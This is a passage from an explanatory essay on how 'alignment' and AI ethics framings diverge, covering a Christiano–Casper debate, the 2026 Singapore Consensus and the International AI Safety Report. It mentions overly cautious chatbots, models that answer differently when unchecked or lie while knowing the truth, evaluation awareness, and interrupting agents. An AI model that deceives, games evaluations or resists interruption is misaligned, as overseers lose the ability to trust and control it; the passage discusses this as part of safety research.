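Shortly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Christiano wrote that he worked on alignment mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20 percent. He was glad to test alignment methods on existing systems, which often made things up and defended their mistakes. But he feared that companies would use alignment to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by them might turn against alignment itself, including the part meant to prevent extinction.

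Christiano wanted to keep alignment separate from the question of how developers should make their systems behave. Alignment would let a developer decide whether its system discusses politics or writes sexual content, and he took no side on those choices. A commenter thought some of the backlash might be reasonable, because a system that does exactly what its designers want could give a few companies or governments enormous power. Christiano replied that people with that concern should oppose harmful uses of AI, or its development altogether, rather than research that makes AI less likely to kill everyone.

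Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability, agreed that a backlash was possible but gave three reasons for working on present problems too. Harms that fall short of extinction matter in themselves. Solving them would also produce tools and laws that people could build on later. Self-driving cars, for instance, need ways to detect unusual situations, and rules against discriminatory software would create a legal system that could also slow the release of dangerous models. Finally, safety researchers need allies, and Casper thought they had made more enemies by dismissing work on present harms than they ever would by making chatbots inoffensive.

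Christiano mostly accepted this, but he still wanted people to know what his research was for. He was working on ways to tell when a model produces an answer for an unusual reason, such as having detected that nobody can check it. Anyone judging this as car safety research would find it bizarre, because engineers can check whether a car really detected a pedestrian, and a car doesn't drive well in tests in order to drive badly later. It would make more sense for engineers to start with the failures that cause the most crashes.

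Casper found it hard to imagine a tool that could catch a deceptive model but not help with a faulty car, since both go wrong on some inputs. Another participant suggested a lie detector, because a lying model represents the truth internally but doesn't output it, whereas a car that crashes usually can't drive safely. Casper answered that the method behind one such detector, which compares a network's activity on contrasting statements, could also look for other things. They came close to agreeing that improving the general method would help with both problems, while tuning it to detect lies would mostly help with deception.

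The meaning of "alignment" has shifted in the direction Christiano feared. The glossary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, of which Casper was a lead writer, defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

### How official documents combine the framings

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, contributed to the Singapore Consensus after a meeting in May 2026. It groups its priorities for policymakers under seven headings, ranging from present harms to loss of control. The Singapore Consensus says risk assessment should study the harm AI does now and forecast the harm it might do later. Its glossary includes AGI and superintelligence.

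The contributors could agree on this partly because a list of priorities doesn't allocate money. Like the 2015 open letter, it lets people support the same document while disagreeing about what should come first. It covers only general-purpose systems, not narrow ones such as self-driving cars, and none of its seven headings is about discrimination, the subject of much AI ethics research.

The Consensus takes its scope and much of its structure from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and 29 governments back. That report's 2026 edition covers evaluation awareness, which matters under both framings.

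A companion report on agents connects the two framings more closely. One of its ten principles for companies that use agents now is interruptibility, meaning that people can stop an agent while it is working. In 2015, Soares and colleagues could study this only in theory.

An institute's name can be a poor guide to its framing, as Britain's shows. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias. The change moved the institute further from AI ethics but not from AGI, and five months later it launched the Alignment Project on the grounds that "methods that work for today's models may not hold up tomorrow".
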